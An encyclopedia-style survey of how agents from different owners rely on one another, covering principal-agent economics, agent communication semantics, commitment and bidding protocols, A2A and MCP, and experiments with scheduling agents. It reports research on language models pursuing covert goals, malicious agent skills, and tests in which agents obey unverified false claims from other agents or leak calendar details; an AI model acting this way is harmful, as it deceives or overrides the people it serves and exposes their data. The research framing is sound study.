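# Contracts, norms, protocols and trust evaluations in multi-agent systems

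## Agents that rely on one another without seeing inside one another

In computer science, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, either its own or its owner's. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that trade, share tasks, bargain or exchange information. A company that builds every agent can program them all to cooperate. When different parties build and own the agents, each agent serves its owner and cannot see how the others make decisions. Computer scientists and economists have developed four mechanisms that let such agents rely on one another. Protocols specify which messages and actions are valid. Contracts tie payment to results. Norms define what members of a group may and must do, and set penalties for violations. Trust evaluations help agents choose partners based on evidence about past results.

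### Agents and open systems

According to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), the usual list of an agent's traits goes back to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 described an agent as autonomous, reactive, proactive and socially able. Such a program acts without step-by-step instruction, responds to events, takes the initiative and deals with other agents. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents from artefacts, the tools and resources that agents use and that pursue no goals of their own. For example, a program that decides which flight databases are worth paying for on behalf of a travel firm is an agent, while the databases are artefacts.

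An open multi-agent system is one that agents from different builders and owners can join and leave. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, instead call a system open if its members' internal workings are not public, its members need not share any notion of the common good, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Members of such a system may break its rules by accident, or on purpose when a breach serves their goals. This definition does not cover joining and leaving, which Artikis and Sergot assign to a separate admission procedure in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*.

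Free exit matters a good deal for reliance, though. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes a seller agent that delivers poor goods, leaves as soon as the money arrives and comes back under a new identity. Agents already have trouble predicting what a partner will do when its design is hidden, and free exit also makes the partner hard to punish afterwards.

Systems of this kind now exist at scale. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study of more than 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, in which 6.7% of attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded. It also lists a supply-chain attack with 1,184 malicious "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. The paper attributes such problems to a lack of institutions, though ordinary security failures may explain some of them. The attack still shows the risk an agent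 takes when it installs a stranger's code and relies only on the stranger's description of it.

### Results, visible conduct and hidden process

Suppose a buyer agent hires a provider agent to write a report. The buyer and others can check the result, meaning the report the provider delivers, though they may make mistakes. The buyer can also observe the provider's visible conduct, meaning the messages it sends, the tool calls that leave a trace outside it, and when it delivers. The buyer cannot observe the hidden process, which includes how much effort the provider put in, which model it ran, and what it considered and dropped.

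The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a technical standard that more than 150 organisations support by Ghumare's (2026) count, sets almost the same boundary. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* describes agents that collaborate without sharing memory, tools or context. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* lists what a client receives when it delegates a task through the protocol: a card with the other agent's identity and skills, a task number, the states that the task passes through, such as "working" or "completed", and the finished product, called an "artifact". The client does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The provider's side writes the card, so the listed skills are claims for which the client has not yet seen evidence.

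*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives reasons why even a supervisor that hands out subtasks within one system sees little of how its sub-agents carry them out. The agents run on large language models, neural networks that produce text. Each sub-agent works from its own context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at once, and the supervisor does not automatically see what was in it. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are hard to translate into reasons even for someone who can read all of them. A sub-agent also usually writes its explanation afterwards, from reasoning that the supervisor never saw.

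Full logs would remove some of these obstacles, and within one company they may be enough. Between companies, logs can expose clients' data and working methods. *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems* (2014) already listed privacy among the problems of communication in open systems. Artikis and Sergot accept limited access and write rules only about conduct that outsiders can observe. In their main example, an online market for digital goods called NetBill, the public rules may let a merchant quote any price, while the merchant's own designers forbid quotes below cost. The public rules can be enforced without any knowledge of the designers' restriction.

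### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists first encountered this difficulty in relationships between people. In 1973 Stephen Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. "Agent" here means a role, so the buyer program can be both its owner's agent and the principal of the provider it hires.

Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two forms of the problem. In one, hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, typically how much effort it makes. Arrow specified that the action must affect the outcome without fully determining it, so luck also plays a part. If careful work always produced a correct report and careless work always produced a wrong one, the buyer could infer the provider's effort from the report.

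With hidden information, the agent knows something that the principal does not, such as how able the agent is or what the work costs it. Arrow's examples include people who know better than their insurer how likely they are to die young, and factories under central planning that understate what they can produce to get targets that are easier to meet. The principal may watch the agent's action and still not know whether it was the right one.

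Economists often call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection". Arrow traced both terms to insurance, where a fire policy makes the owner less careful. Here, moral hazard means the temptation to save effort when others see only the result. Rauba and colleagues illustrate adverse selection with used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one offer an average price, so the owners of sound cars withdraw and the average price falls.

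The two problems need different remedies. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) contrasts rules that reward truthful reports with payments that reward effort. A buyer that knew all of the provider's costs would still face hidden action because, as *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) states, the agent has no interest of its own in the principal's outcome.

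Rauba and colleagues base part of their case on evidence that language models sometimes pursue covert goals. When agents have different owners, the problem can arise without covert goals, because careful work uses more computing, which the provider's owner pays for while the buyer gets the benefit.

### A buyer, a provider and one report

The value of a result is what it is worth to the party that receives it, and its cost is what producing it takes from the party that delivers it. Value minus cost is the surplus, which the two parties divide between them. Because results depend partly on luck, each party calculates its expected utility by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the products. The provider's expected utility is the expected payment minus the cost, and the buyer's is the expected value minus the expected payment. In the example below, both parties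 are risk neutral, as Dütting and colleagues also assume, so an even chance of 100 or nothing is as good to them as a certain 50.

A correct report is worth 100 to the buyer and a wrong one is worth 0. The provider can work cheaply, at a cost of 5, and get the report right half the time, or work carefully, at a cost of 20, and get it right 90% of the time. The buyer finds out afterwards whether the report was correct but never learns which way the provider worked. The last two columns show how the surplus divides if the buyer pays a flat fee of 30 whether the report is right or wrong.

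| Way of working | Cost | Chance correct | Expected value | Surplus | Provider gets (fee 30) | Buyer gets (fee 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 5 | 50% | 50 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Careful | 20 | 90% | 90 | 70 | 10 | 60 |

Careful work costs 15 more than cheap work but adds 40 in expected value, so it raises the surplus from 45 to 70. Under a flat fee *f*, the provider still chooses cheap work, because it earns *f* − 5 that way and *f* − 20 by working carefully, a difference of 15 whatever the fee.

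Raising the fee therefore does not help. At a fee of 55, careful work would leave each side with 35, and both would be better off than with cheap work at 30. But once the buyer has agreed to 55, the provider can still work cheaply and keep 50, while the buyer loses 5 on average. A buyer that expects this will refuse any flat fee above 50, the expected value of cheap work. The two sides can still trade at lower fees, but they lose the extra surplus of 25 that careful work would have created. Real prices often have this weakness because they don't depend on whether the answer was right. Dütting and colleagues observe that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or by the token, the small unit of text a model reads and writes.

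The buyer also learns little about effort from a single result. If the buyer starts out thinking careful and cheap work are equally likely, one correct report raises the probability of careful work only to 64% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)). One wrong report lowers it to 17% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5)), so the provider may still have worked carefully and had bad luck.

The buyer faces hidden information when it is unsure of the provider's costs. Careful work yields a surplus of 90 minus its cost, and cheap work yields 45, so careful work is worthwhile only if it costs the provider less than 45. The buyer may be unable to tell a provider with a cost of 20 from one with a cost of 60, and insisting on careful work from the second would reduce the surplus from 45 to 30.

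### Four mechanisms

Left to themselves, the buyer and the provider therefore settle for cheap work. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes the same gap on a larger scale, where agents gather information, post content and negotiate for their users across the internet with no common protocol, norms or way to resolve disputes. It argues that such agents do not form a society, however often they interact.

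A protocol defines what agents' messages and actions officially mean. In NetBill, the consumer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one and the consumer accepts. The merchant then sends the goods to a trusted server, and the consumer sends it a payment order. The server completes the exchange, or cancels it if the payment fails to clear or the goods fall short of the agreed quality. Artikis and colleagues stress the difference between an act and its meaning. A raised hand counts as a bid at an auction only if the rules empower that person to bid at that moment. Protocols can therefore settle whether the buyer ordered a report and at what price, but they may not change how much effort the provider puts into it.

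Contracts deal with effort. A contract ties a payment, a duty or a limit to something that both sides can check, such as whether the report was correct. In the model of Dütting and colleagues, the principal cannot see the agent's actions, so it announces a payment for each possible outcome before the agent chooses how to work. In the example, a buyer that pays enough extra for a correct report can make careful work the provider's better choice.

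Much of working life does not rely on tying pay to results. Arrow pointed out that the physician fits the hidden-action model almost perfectly, since the patient cannot monitor the physician's diligence, yet physicians' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers. He attributed this largely to professional ethics, formal punishment and reputation, which he said the economic models of the time left out.

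Norms and their sanctions cover part of what Arrow had in mind. A norm classes an action, or a failure to act, as permitted, forbidden or obligatory for everyone in the group, and a breach can lead to a sanction. Artikis and colleagues give the example of an auction house that bars bidders from later auctions if they bid out of turn. A marketplace for reports might likewise oblige every provider to list its sources, which any buyer can check. However, Luck, Munroe and colleagues (2004) explain in *Trust and Norms for Interaction* that a punishment influences an agent only if it interferes with something the agent wants, so exclusion has little effect on a provider that already planned to leave.

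A trust evaluation estimates how likely an agent is to deliver, using evidence from direct dealings with it or from others' accounts. If a provider got 18 of its last 20 reports right, the buyer has good reason to expect careful work; 10 out of 20 suggests low-effort work. Buyers use the estimate to choose who gets the next job, so a provider that wants that job has a reason to take care over the current one, even though the estimate doesn't change any payment or forbid anything.

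### Trust in a partner and trust in the rules

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will return a favour, even though it could gain by defecting. They distinguish individual-level trust from system-level trust. With individual-level trust, an agent holds beliefs about the honesty and reliability of a particular partner. A buyer relies on this kind of trust when it consults a provider's record. With system-level trust, the rules of the system force its members to be trustworthy, so an agent can deal with a partner it knows nothing about. For example, a buyer might use a marketplace because the marketplace withholds payment for wrong reports.

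The rules of an interaction can protect one side but not the other. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of an English auction, in which bidders call out rising prices. Bidders can trust the auction to some extent because everyone hears the bids and the auctioneer cannot tamper with them. But the auctioneer cannot rely on it to reveal how much the winner values the item, since the winner only has to bid slightly more than the last rival.

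In their view, the level of system rules and the level of agents' own judgements make up for each other's weaknesses. Rules that guarantee good behaviour can make a system less efficient or require more computation than it has available, and agents must then judge partners for themselves. An agent in a large, changing population may never gather the information it needs to do this, and tighter rules then reduce how much it has to know.

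How much of each to use depends on who is in the system. Luck and colleagues classify imaginary societies by how strict their norms are, how malicious their members are and how much those members trust one another. Agents fare worst when they readily trust malicious partners and the rules are lax. Among well-meaning agents, strict enforcement hinders everyone without protecting anyone. No experiment supports this classification, and its advice is hard to follow for a designer who cannot tell in advance who will join.

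Individual-level trust also requires a way to recognise an agent when it returns, as do rules that punish agents by excluding them or damaging their reputation. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore treat authentication as a basic requirement. A certification authority can vouch that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular party, so the buyer knows whom it is dealing with, but an ordinary identity certificate does not show whether that party will do careful work.

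## Interaction protocols: rules for messages and commitments

A buyer that knows whom it is dealing with also needs to know what the other agent's messages mean. If a provider writes "I agree to write the report", this could be a forecast, a statement of intent or a promise the buyer can hold it to. Protocols exist to remove this ambiguity. The first designers of agent languages defined a message by what its sender believed and intended. Most researchers later abandoned this approach because nobody outside the agent could check its beliefs and intentions.

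### Messages defined by the sender's mind

One of the earliest agent languages, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), came out of a research programme supported by ARPA, the US defence research agency. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes a message as a wrapper around some content. The wrapper opens with a "performative", which names the kind of act the sender performs, such as asking, telling or subscribing. Other fields name the receiver, the language of the content and the vocabulary it assumes. To learn the price of IBM shares, for example, an agent sends a stock server an "ask-one" message containing the query, or "ask-all" to get every answer. KQML software ignores the content, so two agents can use any content language they both understand. An agent that doesn't know whom to ask can turn to a "facilitator", a helper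 agent that passes the question on or replies with the name of a suitable agent.

Finin and colleagues modelled each agent as having one store of knowledge for its beliefs and another for its goals. In 1994, Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin used such mental terms to give KQML's messages a formal meaning. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) restates their definitions. An agent may tell another agent X only if the sender believes X and knows that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes X. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes X.

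France Télécom took the same approach with its language Arcol. In a *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, it offered Arcol to a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which based its own language on it. The standard that FIPA (2002) issued defines the act "inform" by a condition on the sender *i*, who tells the receiver *j* that a statement φ is true:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

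The first part means that *i* believes φ. The second means that *i* does not already believe that *j* has a view on φ, whether a firm belief (Bif) or a leaning one way or the other (Uif). The intended effect, Bⱼφ, is that *j* comes to believe φ. In the standard's example, one agent informs another that it is raining.

FIPA defined several of its other messages in terms of "inform". To "agree" to do something is to inform the other agent that one intends to do it. By this definition, a provider that agrees to write a report has only described its intention. If it drops the intention an hour later, the message was still correct when sent, and the definition gives the buyer no claim against the provider.

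The definitions also assume that agents are sincere. In a footnote to two related acts, FIPA conceded that an agent might not want to be, for example to protect confidential information, and put such cases outside the scope of the standard. That is a large exclusion for agents that bargain for different owners.

### A standard that nobody can test

Vieira and colleagues trace the main objection to two 1998 papers, one by Michael Wooldridge and one by Munindar Singh. Singh argues that firms build agents to a common standard so that the agents can work together, and that the standard is useless unless somebody can find out which agent departed from the standard when an exchange breaks down. FIPA did at least require any agent that used one of its acts to use it as defined.

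In an open system, the other agents, their owners or some certifying body test whether an agent complies. They see only messages and other visible conduct, so any test of compliance has to rest on public facts.

Other agents cannot observe what an agent believes. Singh's example, like FIPA's, was an agent that tells another that it is raining. Under a mental definition, the sender complies only if it believes what it says. The receiver can't determine this by checking the weather, because an agent with a faulty sensor may sincerely report rain on a dry day, and an agent that made the report up may happen to be right.

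Even access to an agent's program might not show what the agent believes. Most programs contain no list labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists can behave so differently that it is unclear whether they believe the same things. If a belief needs no explicit place in the code, anyone can attribute any belief to any program, and the only ground for calling an agent compliant would be its designer's word. Singh concluded that the meaning of a message has to rest on the conventions of the group that uses it and on the claims it gives others against the sender.

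Agents built on language models make the problem worse. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh et al., 2026) rejects KQML's assumption of formally specified beliefs and intentions as untenable for agents with such opaque internals.

### Keeping beliefs, but in public

Some researchers thought Singh had given up too much. Vieira and colleagues showed that one can say exactly what an agent believes if its programming language defines belief. In AgentSpeak, a language for programming agents, an agent's beliefs are the entries in a particular store, and a message changes that store in specified ways. This answers the worry that beliefs have no definite place in a program. It doesn't help a buyer that cannot inspect the provider's program, and Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their results formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents.

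Another reply does not require inspecting an agent's internal state. In *ACL Semantics Between Social Commitments and Mental Attitudes*, Boella, Damiano and colleagues (2006) attach beliefs and goals to the roles agents play in a dialogue and keep a public record of these attitudes. A provider that tells the buyer "all the sources are genuine" gives its role that belief, regardless of what its program computes internally. In *A Synthesis Between Mental Attitudes and Social Commitments in Agent Communication Languages*, Boella, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2005) expect whoever plays a role to act as if it held the role's attitudes and to keep them consistent. If the provider later writes that it never checked the sources, the buyer can point to the contradiction.

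One attraction of this approach was that designers could keep the logic and software they had built for FIPA's language. It also amounts to accepting Singh's main point, because a publicly attributed belief works much like a commitment to stand by a statement. The remaining difference is largely one of vocabulary, but it has some practical effect. *Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* objects that researchers had not characterised commitments clearly and that commitments had no connection to how agents reason. An agent that plans in terms of beliefs and goals still has to work out what its commitments give it reason to do.

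Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* still gives belief a role. Each message carries three public claims, an idea Singh took from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A provider that informs the buyer that the report is finished is committed to its being finished, to believing that it is, and to having grounds for saying so. The buyer can check the first claim, but can usually catch a breach of the second only if the provider contradicts itself.

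| Message | FIPA: the sender | Singh: the sender is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| "The report is finished" | believes that it is finished | its being finished |
| "I will write the report" | intends to write it | writing it |
| "Please write the report" | intends the provider to write it | the provider's being bound to accept such requests |

As the last row shows, a request creates a duty only if the receiver has accepted it or already owes the sender that service.

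By 2011 the field had largely accepted the public view. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis et al., 2011), nine researchers who disagreed on much else agreed that meaning in open systems must rest on social rather than mental concepts, that FIPA's definitions did not suit open settings, and that commitments were an important tool. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis added that commitments alone would not be enough.

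### One commitment from offer to delivery

A commitment has four parts. The debtor makes it, the creditor receives it, the condition states what must happen first, and the promised result is what the debtor will then bring about. Researchers write it as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). Singh adds the group within which the parties deal, since the group's rules decide what happens to commitments that go wrong. Suppose the provider in the running example offers a report for the flat fee of 30:

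C(provider, buyer, buyer pays 30, provider delivers the report by Friday)

The provider creates this commitment by sending the offer. It owes nothing until the buyer pays, and if the buyer never pays, the offer lapses without a breach. When the buyer pays 30, the condition is met and the provider owes the report unconditionally. Researchers call this step detachment. Delivering the report by Friday discharges the commitment. If Friday passes without a report, the provider has violated the commitment, and anyone with access to the payment and delivery records can establish that.

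The parties can also change the commitment before it is fulfilled. The buyer, as creditor, can release the provider, perhaps because it has found the information elsewhere. The provider can then decline to deliver without breaking the commitment. The provider cannot release itself. If it withdraws after payment, the group's rules must determine what it owes instead. Singh calls such rules metacommitments, or commitments about commitments. One might require the provider to return the 30.

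The provider can also delegate the job to a second provider, which then becomes the debtor. Designers have to decide whether the first provider stays responsible if the second one fails. This decision matters a lot to the buyer, which chose the first provider and may know nothing about the second.

The buyer's protection depends on how the promised result is worded. If the provider promised "a report by Friday", careless work discharges the commitment as fully as careful work does. If it promised "a correct report by Friday", it will break the commitment half the time when it works carelessly and one time in ten when it works carefully. The buyer can then prove a breach, although it still can't tell carelessness from bad luck in any one case. A promise "to work carefully" would give the buyer a condition it can't check, as FIPA's definitions did.

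### Order, commitments or information

The simplest way to write a protocol is to list the permitted sequences of messages, such as a request followed by a quote, acceptance, payment and delivery. Engineers often write such a protocol as a finite-state machine, which is a set of stages and the messages that lead from one stage to the next. These machines are easy to build, and a program can check any exchange against them.

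Singh objected that a state machine treats messages as tokens without meaning. If a designer replaced every message name with a nonsense word, the machine would run exactly as before. It therefore rejects a provider that delivers the report before the buyer has paid, though this harms nobody, and accepts one that cheats the buyer by sending an empty file at the delivery stage. Chopra and colleagues similarly note that a conventional protocol for settling a trade between banks shows which messages they exchange, but not that settlement discharges what each bank owes the other.

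A commitment protocol defines each message by its effect on who owes what. An offer creates a commitment, payment detaches it and delivery discharges it. The agents may follow any sequence of messages that leaves no commitment broken. They can pay first or deliver first, or skip the quote if the provider has a standing offer.

In the joint paper, Frank Dignum warned that protocols built on meaning need more computation to allow this freedom, and advised designers to ask whether their application justifies the extra computation. Jamal Bentahar thought it intractable to specify every state that such a protocol allows, and proposed specifying only what is forbidden.

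Commitments also cause trouble when the two sides have seen different messages. Suppose the provider may withdraw its offer until the buyer accepts. If the withdrawal and the acceptance cross in transit, the buyer will conclude that it is owed a report, and the provider that it owes nothing. No central record shows which is right. Amit Chopra and colleagues describe such a mismatch between a customer and a merchant. Chopra and Munindar Singh had already redefined the operations on commitments to avoid such mismatches.

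Singh approached the ordering problem differently in 2011, with the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). A BSPL protocol does not list sequences. For each message it states which pieces of information the sender must already have and which pieces the message creates. In the running example:

| Message | Sender | Information needed | Information created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | none | order number, topic |
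| Quote | Provider | order number, topic | price |
| Payment | Buyer | order number, price | payment reference |
| Delivery | Provider | order number, topic, price | report |

These dependencies determine which messages must come before others. The provider needs the topic before it can quote a price, and the buyer needs the price before it can pay. Payment and delivery don't depend on each other, so either may come first. If the designer wants the buyer to see the report before paying, the designer adds "report" to the information that payment needs.

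In BSPL, each piece of information can have only one value per order, which helps with the crossed messages. The designer can make acceptance and withdrawal mutually exclusive by having both messages create the same item, "decision". A program that checks the protocol will then flag it as unsafe, because the buyer and the provider could each create a decision before hearing from the other. One remedy is to let only the buyer create the decision, so that a provider that wants to withdraw has to ask the buyer. BSPL controls what agents can send and when, but it doesn't specify who owes what. A designer can define commitments on top of it.

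### What A2A and MCP specify

Few of these ideas appear in the protocols that language-model agents now use. Kampik and colleagues observed in 2022 that FIPA's standards had received little attention in recent years. The newer protocols come from web engineering and are not designed to define agents' beliefs or their obligations to one another.

A2A, the agent communication standard described earlier, sends its messages in JSON-RPC, a common format for calling a function on another computer. According to *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025), an agent's public card lists its identity and skills, the addresses where it takes requests, the forms of input and output it can handle, and how a client must prove its identity.

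The provider's side also reports a task's progress, so the state "completed" shows only that the provider considers the task done. The core protocol has no messages for a buyer to accept or reject a report as correct, or for creating, discharging or releasing a commitment. Owners who want these must add them through extensions or agree on them separately. Chugh and colleagues add that A2A provides only messages between pairs of agents, with no operations for groups.

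The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, instead connects an application built on a language model to the tools and data it uses. A server lists its tools, describes each one and specifies the form of its input. The application calls a tool and gets a result back. It is usually connecting to an artefact in the sense of the previous section, such as a database, but a firm could put an agent behind the same interface and the caller might not notice. Under MCP's 2025 specification, applications must treat a server's description of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. The protocol does not guarantee that a tool works as described, or establish who is responsible for a wrong result.

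Mao and colleagues built SEMAP, a system that adds some of the missing rules on top of A2A. It lists the inputs each role needs and the outputs it must produce, specifies the types of content that messages carry, and moves work to the next stage only after a check. They compared it with MetaGPT, an existing framework for teams of agents, mostly by counting failures. On short programming problems, failures fell from 256 to 92 with the small model GPT-4.1-nano and from 112 to 34 with DeepSeek-V3. On larger programs, developed from a one-sentence request, failures with GPT-4.1-nano fell only from 103 to 90, and its coordination failures between agents stayed at nine.

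These results are preliminary. Another language model classified the failures. Mao and colleagues did not test the three additions separately, so the gain may come from any of them or from other differences between the two systems. The agents also worked as one team rather than for separate owners whose interests could conflict.

### Ten attempts to arrange a meeting

Chugh and colleagues tested what happens when agents representing different people have a messaging system but no agreed rules for using it. They chose a task that a single agent could solve if it had everyone's calendar. In one scenario, students' agents each sought a separate 30-minute meeting with a professor whose calendar was nearly full. In the other, the professor's agent had to arrange a single 30-minute meeting with the teaching assistants. The number of students or assistants was one, three, five or seven.

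The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. In one set-up they all used GPT-5.4, and in the other, one agent, typically the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Each agent had its goals, a calendar and messaging tools, but no guidance on how to conduct a conversation. A run counted as a success only if all the agents agreed on the meeting times and kept every earlier appointment. Chugh and colleagues ran each combination ten times.

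They compared three arrangements for the group meeting. In the first, an agent handled its conversation with each partner separately and did not see the others while writing a reply. In the second, it still wrote to one partner at a time but had all its conversations in a single context. In the third, everyone wrote in a group conversation that delivered messages to all of them in the same order. With five assistants, the results were as follows:

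| Arrangement | Success, all GPT-5.4 | Messages per run | Success, one Opus 4.8 | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | 30% | 242 | 0% | 126 |
| Shared context | 50% | 237 | 90% | 204 |
| Group conversation | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

In the set-up with Opus, success also rose from 0% with separate contexts to 100% with a shared one when there were three assistants, and from 0% to 90% when there were seven. The professor's agent tended to begin by asking everyone when they were free. With separate contexts, it could not combine the answers, so the agents kept exchanging messages without agreeing on a time, or different assistants were given different times for the same meeting. The GPT-5.4 professor more often proposed a time first. With separate contexts, this worked when the time suited everyone but often failed when it didn't.

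Each combination was run ten times, so the difference between 90% and 80% in the table is a single run. A rise from no successes to nine is far too large to be due to chance, but that improvement came from a change within each agent (access to its own conversations), not from any rule between agents.

Shared context had drawbacks. In the scenario with separate student meetings, the professor's agent, when run on Opus, often sent updates about one student's meeting to other students' agents, which added messages and is a privacy problem. Shared context also did not fix the main failure in that scenario: the professor's agent gave out slots in the order students asked, and turned later students away when it could have moved earlier bookings to fit them in. With GPT-5.4 and separate contexts, the success rate fell from 100% with three students to 60% with five.

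Many of the messages were unnecessary. With GPT-5.4, a professor's agent and a student's agent exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange a single meeting, because they kept thanking each other and confirming the booking after making it. The group conversation needed far fewer messages, but each agent began writing its reply before seeing the latest message, so proposals crossed. One professor's agent kept asking for availability that an assistant had already given.

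### When one agent does not cooperate

Chugh and colleagues then replaced one honest agent with a faulty one (which could be broken, badly configured or malicious). An agent that answered promptly but always gave a reason why its principal could not attend was often enough to prevent the meeting. In a group conversation with five assistants, the agents booked the meeting in 10% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 50% with Opus, compared with 60% and 80% when all were honest. The task had not specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone, so the professor's agent cancelled the booking or waited for instructions.

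In other tests, which involved false claims and pressure, honest agents sometimes changed earlier appointments because of a claim they had not verified, in some runs even after noting that they had not verified it. In a test of whether outsiders could misuse ordinary scheduling requests, the professor's agent disclosed its availability and the names of its calendar entries in every run. These results can't be used to rank the two set-ups, because the researchers refined their false claims on the GPT-5.4 agents and then reused them on the others.

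Several of these messages would have passed any check of their form or order. A student's agent needs authority to announce that someone else's appointment has been cancelled, and a protocol can include that requirement only if somebody has specified who has the authority.

### A proposed social harness

A harness is the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and messages. Chugh and colleagues argue that existing harnesses serve an agent's dealings with its own principal, and they propose a second, "social" harness for its dealings with other agents. It would have five layers. The lowest would sign every message so that the receiver knows which agent sent it and for whom that agent acts. The next would provide reliable group operations, such as collecting one answer from every member. It could also hold back an agent's next reply until the group has settled whose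 turn it is, which would stop agents from sending replies that ignore one another's messages.

The third layer is a "personal firewall" that checks each message's form and its sender's authority, and looks for signs of manipulation. The fourth holds the group's rules for a task. For a meeting, these would state how many people must attend, who may postpone it and when the conversation ends. Chugh and colleagues call such rules contracts, but here they count as protocols because they govern messages and attach no payments. In the top layer, institutions would keep signed records of conversations, investigate complaints and impose consequences such as withdrawing an agent's access.

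The proposed design has not yet been tested, and the paper says that its division into layers may be wrong. The paper also says that the design is likely to slow agents down, because taking turns prevents them from working at the same time and the firewall delays every message. It says that training models in good manners would probably not be enough, since each principal picks its own model and harness. But none of the paper's experiments gave the agents a set of rules like those in the fourth layer, or even a plain instruction to stop writing once they had booked the meeting. It is still unknown how many of the failures among honest agents such an instruction would have prevented.

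## Bidding protocols: how agents reveal what work will cost

A buyer that wants a report has to find a provider and agree on a price without knowing what the work would cost each candidate. Bidding protocols help with both tasks, but the best-known early one for software agents only helped with finding a provider. Later researchers added prices, which gave bidders a reason to misstate their costs.

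### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a procedure for dividing a large problem among networked computers. The computer that hands out a task is called the "manager", and the one that carries it out is the "contractor". Any computer can take either role, or both at once for different tasks. In the main example, a network of sensors and processors maps vehicle traffic over a wide area, and each processor needs data from sensors whose owners it has not yet identified.

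The manager starts by broadcasting a task announcement with a short description of the task, a condition that bidders must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. In the traffic example, a bidder had to have a sensor and be in the manager's area, and its bid had to give the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.

Every eligible computer ranks the announcements it has received and, once idle, may bid on the best one. The traffic sensors preferred the nearest manager and waited until just before its deadline to bid, in case a closer one appeared. The manager ranks the bids and sends an award with the details needed to start work. One bidder in the example offered three sensors, and the manager told it to use two. The winning bidder, or contractor, may send interim reports and delivers the result in a final report. It can also split the task and announce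 the pieces to others, becoming the manager for those pieces.

Bids are binding, and a computer can have several outstanding at once, so it may win more tasks than it can start. The surplus waits in a queue. Smith accepted this because letting computers refuse awards would have required extra messages. A manager that receives no bids can ask for immediate replies, such as "busy" or "ineligible", and use them to decide whether to wait or relax its conditions.

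These "contracts" involve no payment. Bids describe capabilities, and no computer gains by exaggerating because they all work on the same problem. Vidal points out in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the standard protocol does not specify how much an agent should bid.

### Bids based on marginal cost

Sandholm (1993) filled this gap with a system called TRACONET, in which dispatch centres of different transport companies pass deliveries to one another. Each centre bids its marginal cost, the extra cost of adding a task to those it already holds. If *f*(*T*) is the lowest total cost of carrying out a set of tasks *T*, a centre that holds the set *H* has the following marginal cost for a new set *N*:

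*f*(*H* ∪ *N*) − *f*(*H*)

A centre that already sends a half-empty truck to a town can add a parcel for very little. Likewise, if a provider's current reports cost it 45 in total and adding the buyer's report would raise the total to 65, its marginal cost for that report is 20. The same report might cost 35 for a provider with no related work.

A centre that wants to give up a delivery works out how much it would save and announces that amount as its maximum price. Other centres bid if they can do the job for less, and the lowest bid wins. Sandholm tested the system on a week of real delivery data from five centres in Finland that belonged to two companies, and the exchanges cut transport costs considerably.

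Bids are harder to calculate when tasks affect one another's cost. If a truck makes two deliveries in a distant town, dropping one saves little because the truck still has to go there, while dropping both saves the whole trip. Sandholm therefore let centres announce groups of deliveries as a single item. Outstanding bids cause a similar problem, because the cost of a new delivery depends on which earlier bids succeed. In the test, centres calculated each bid assuming none of their outstanding bids would win, so they sometimes had to accept deliveries at a loss.

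### Why bidders misstate their costs

In the Finnish test, the price of each job was halfway between the announced maximum and the winning bid. Suppose the buyer in the running example announces a maximum of 60, and three providers, A, B and C, can do careful work at costs of 20, 26 and 35. If A bids its true cost of 20, it receives 40. If it bids 25, it still wins and receives 42.50. The buyer has a similar reason to understate its maximum, since announcing 50 would cut the price from 40 to 35 if A bids 20.

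Agents have a stronger incentive to bid above their costs when the winner is paid its own bid, which Sandholm considered closer to real competition. If A's cost is 20, it earns nothing by winning with a bid of 20 and 5 by winning with a bid of 25.

Misstating costs can also send the job to the wrong provider. If A guesses that B's cost is 32 and bids 30, B can win by bidding 28, and the work then costs 6 more than necessary.

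### Paying the second-lowest bid

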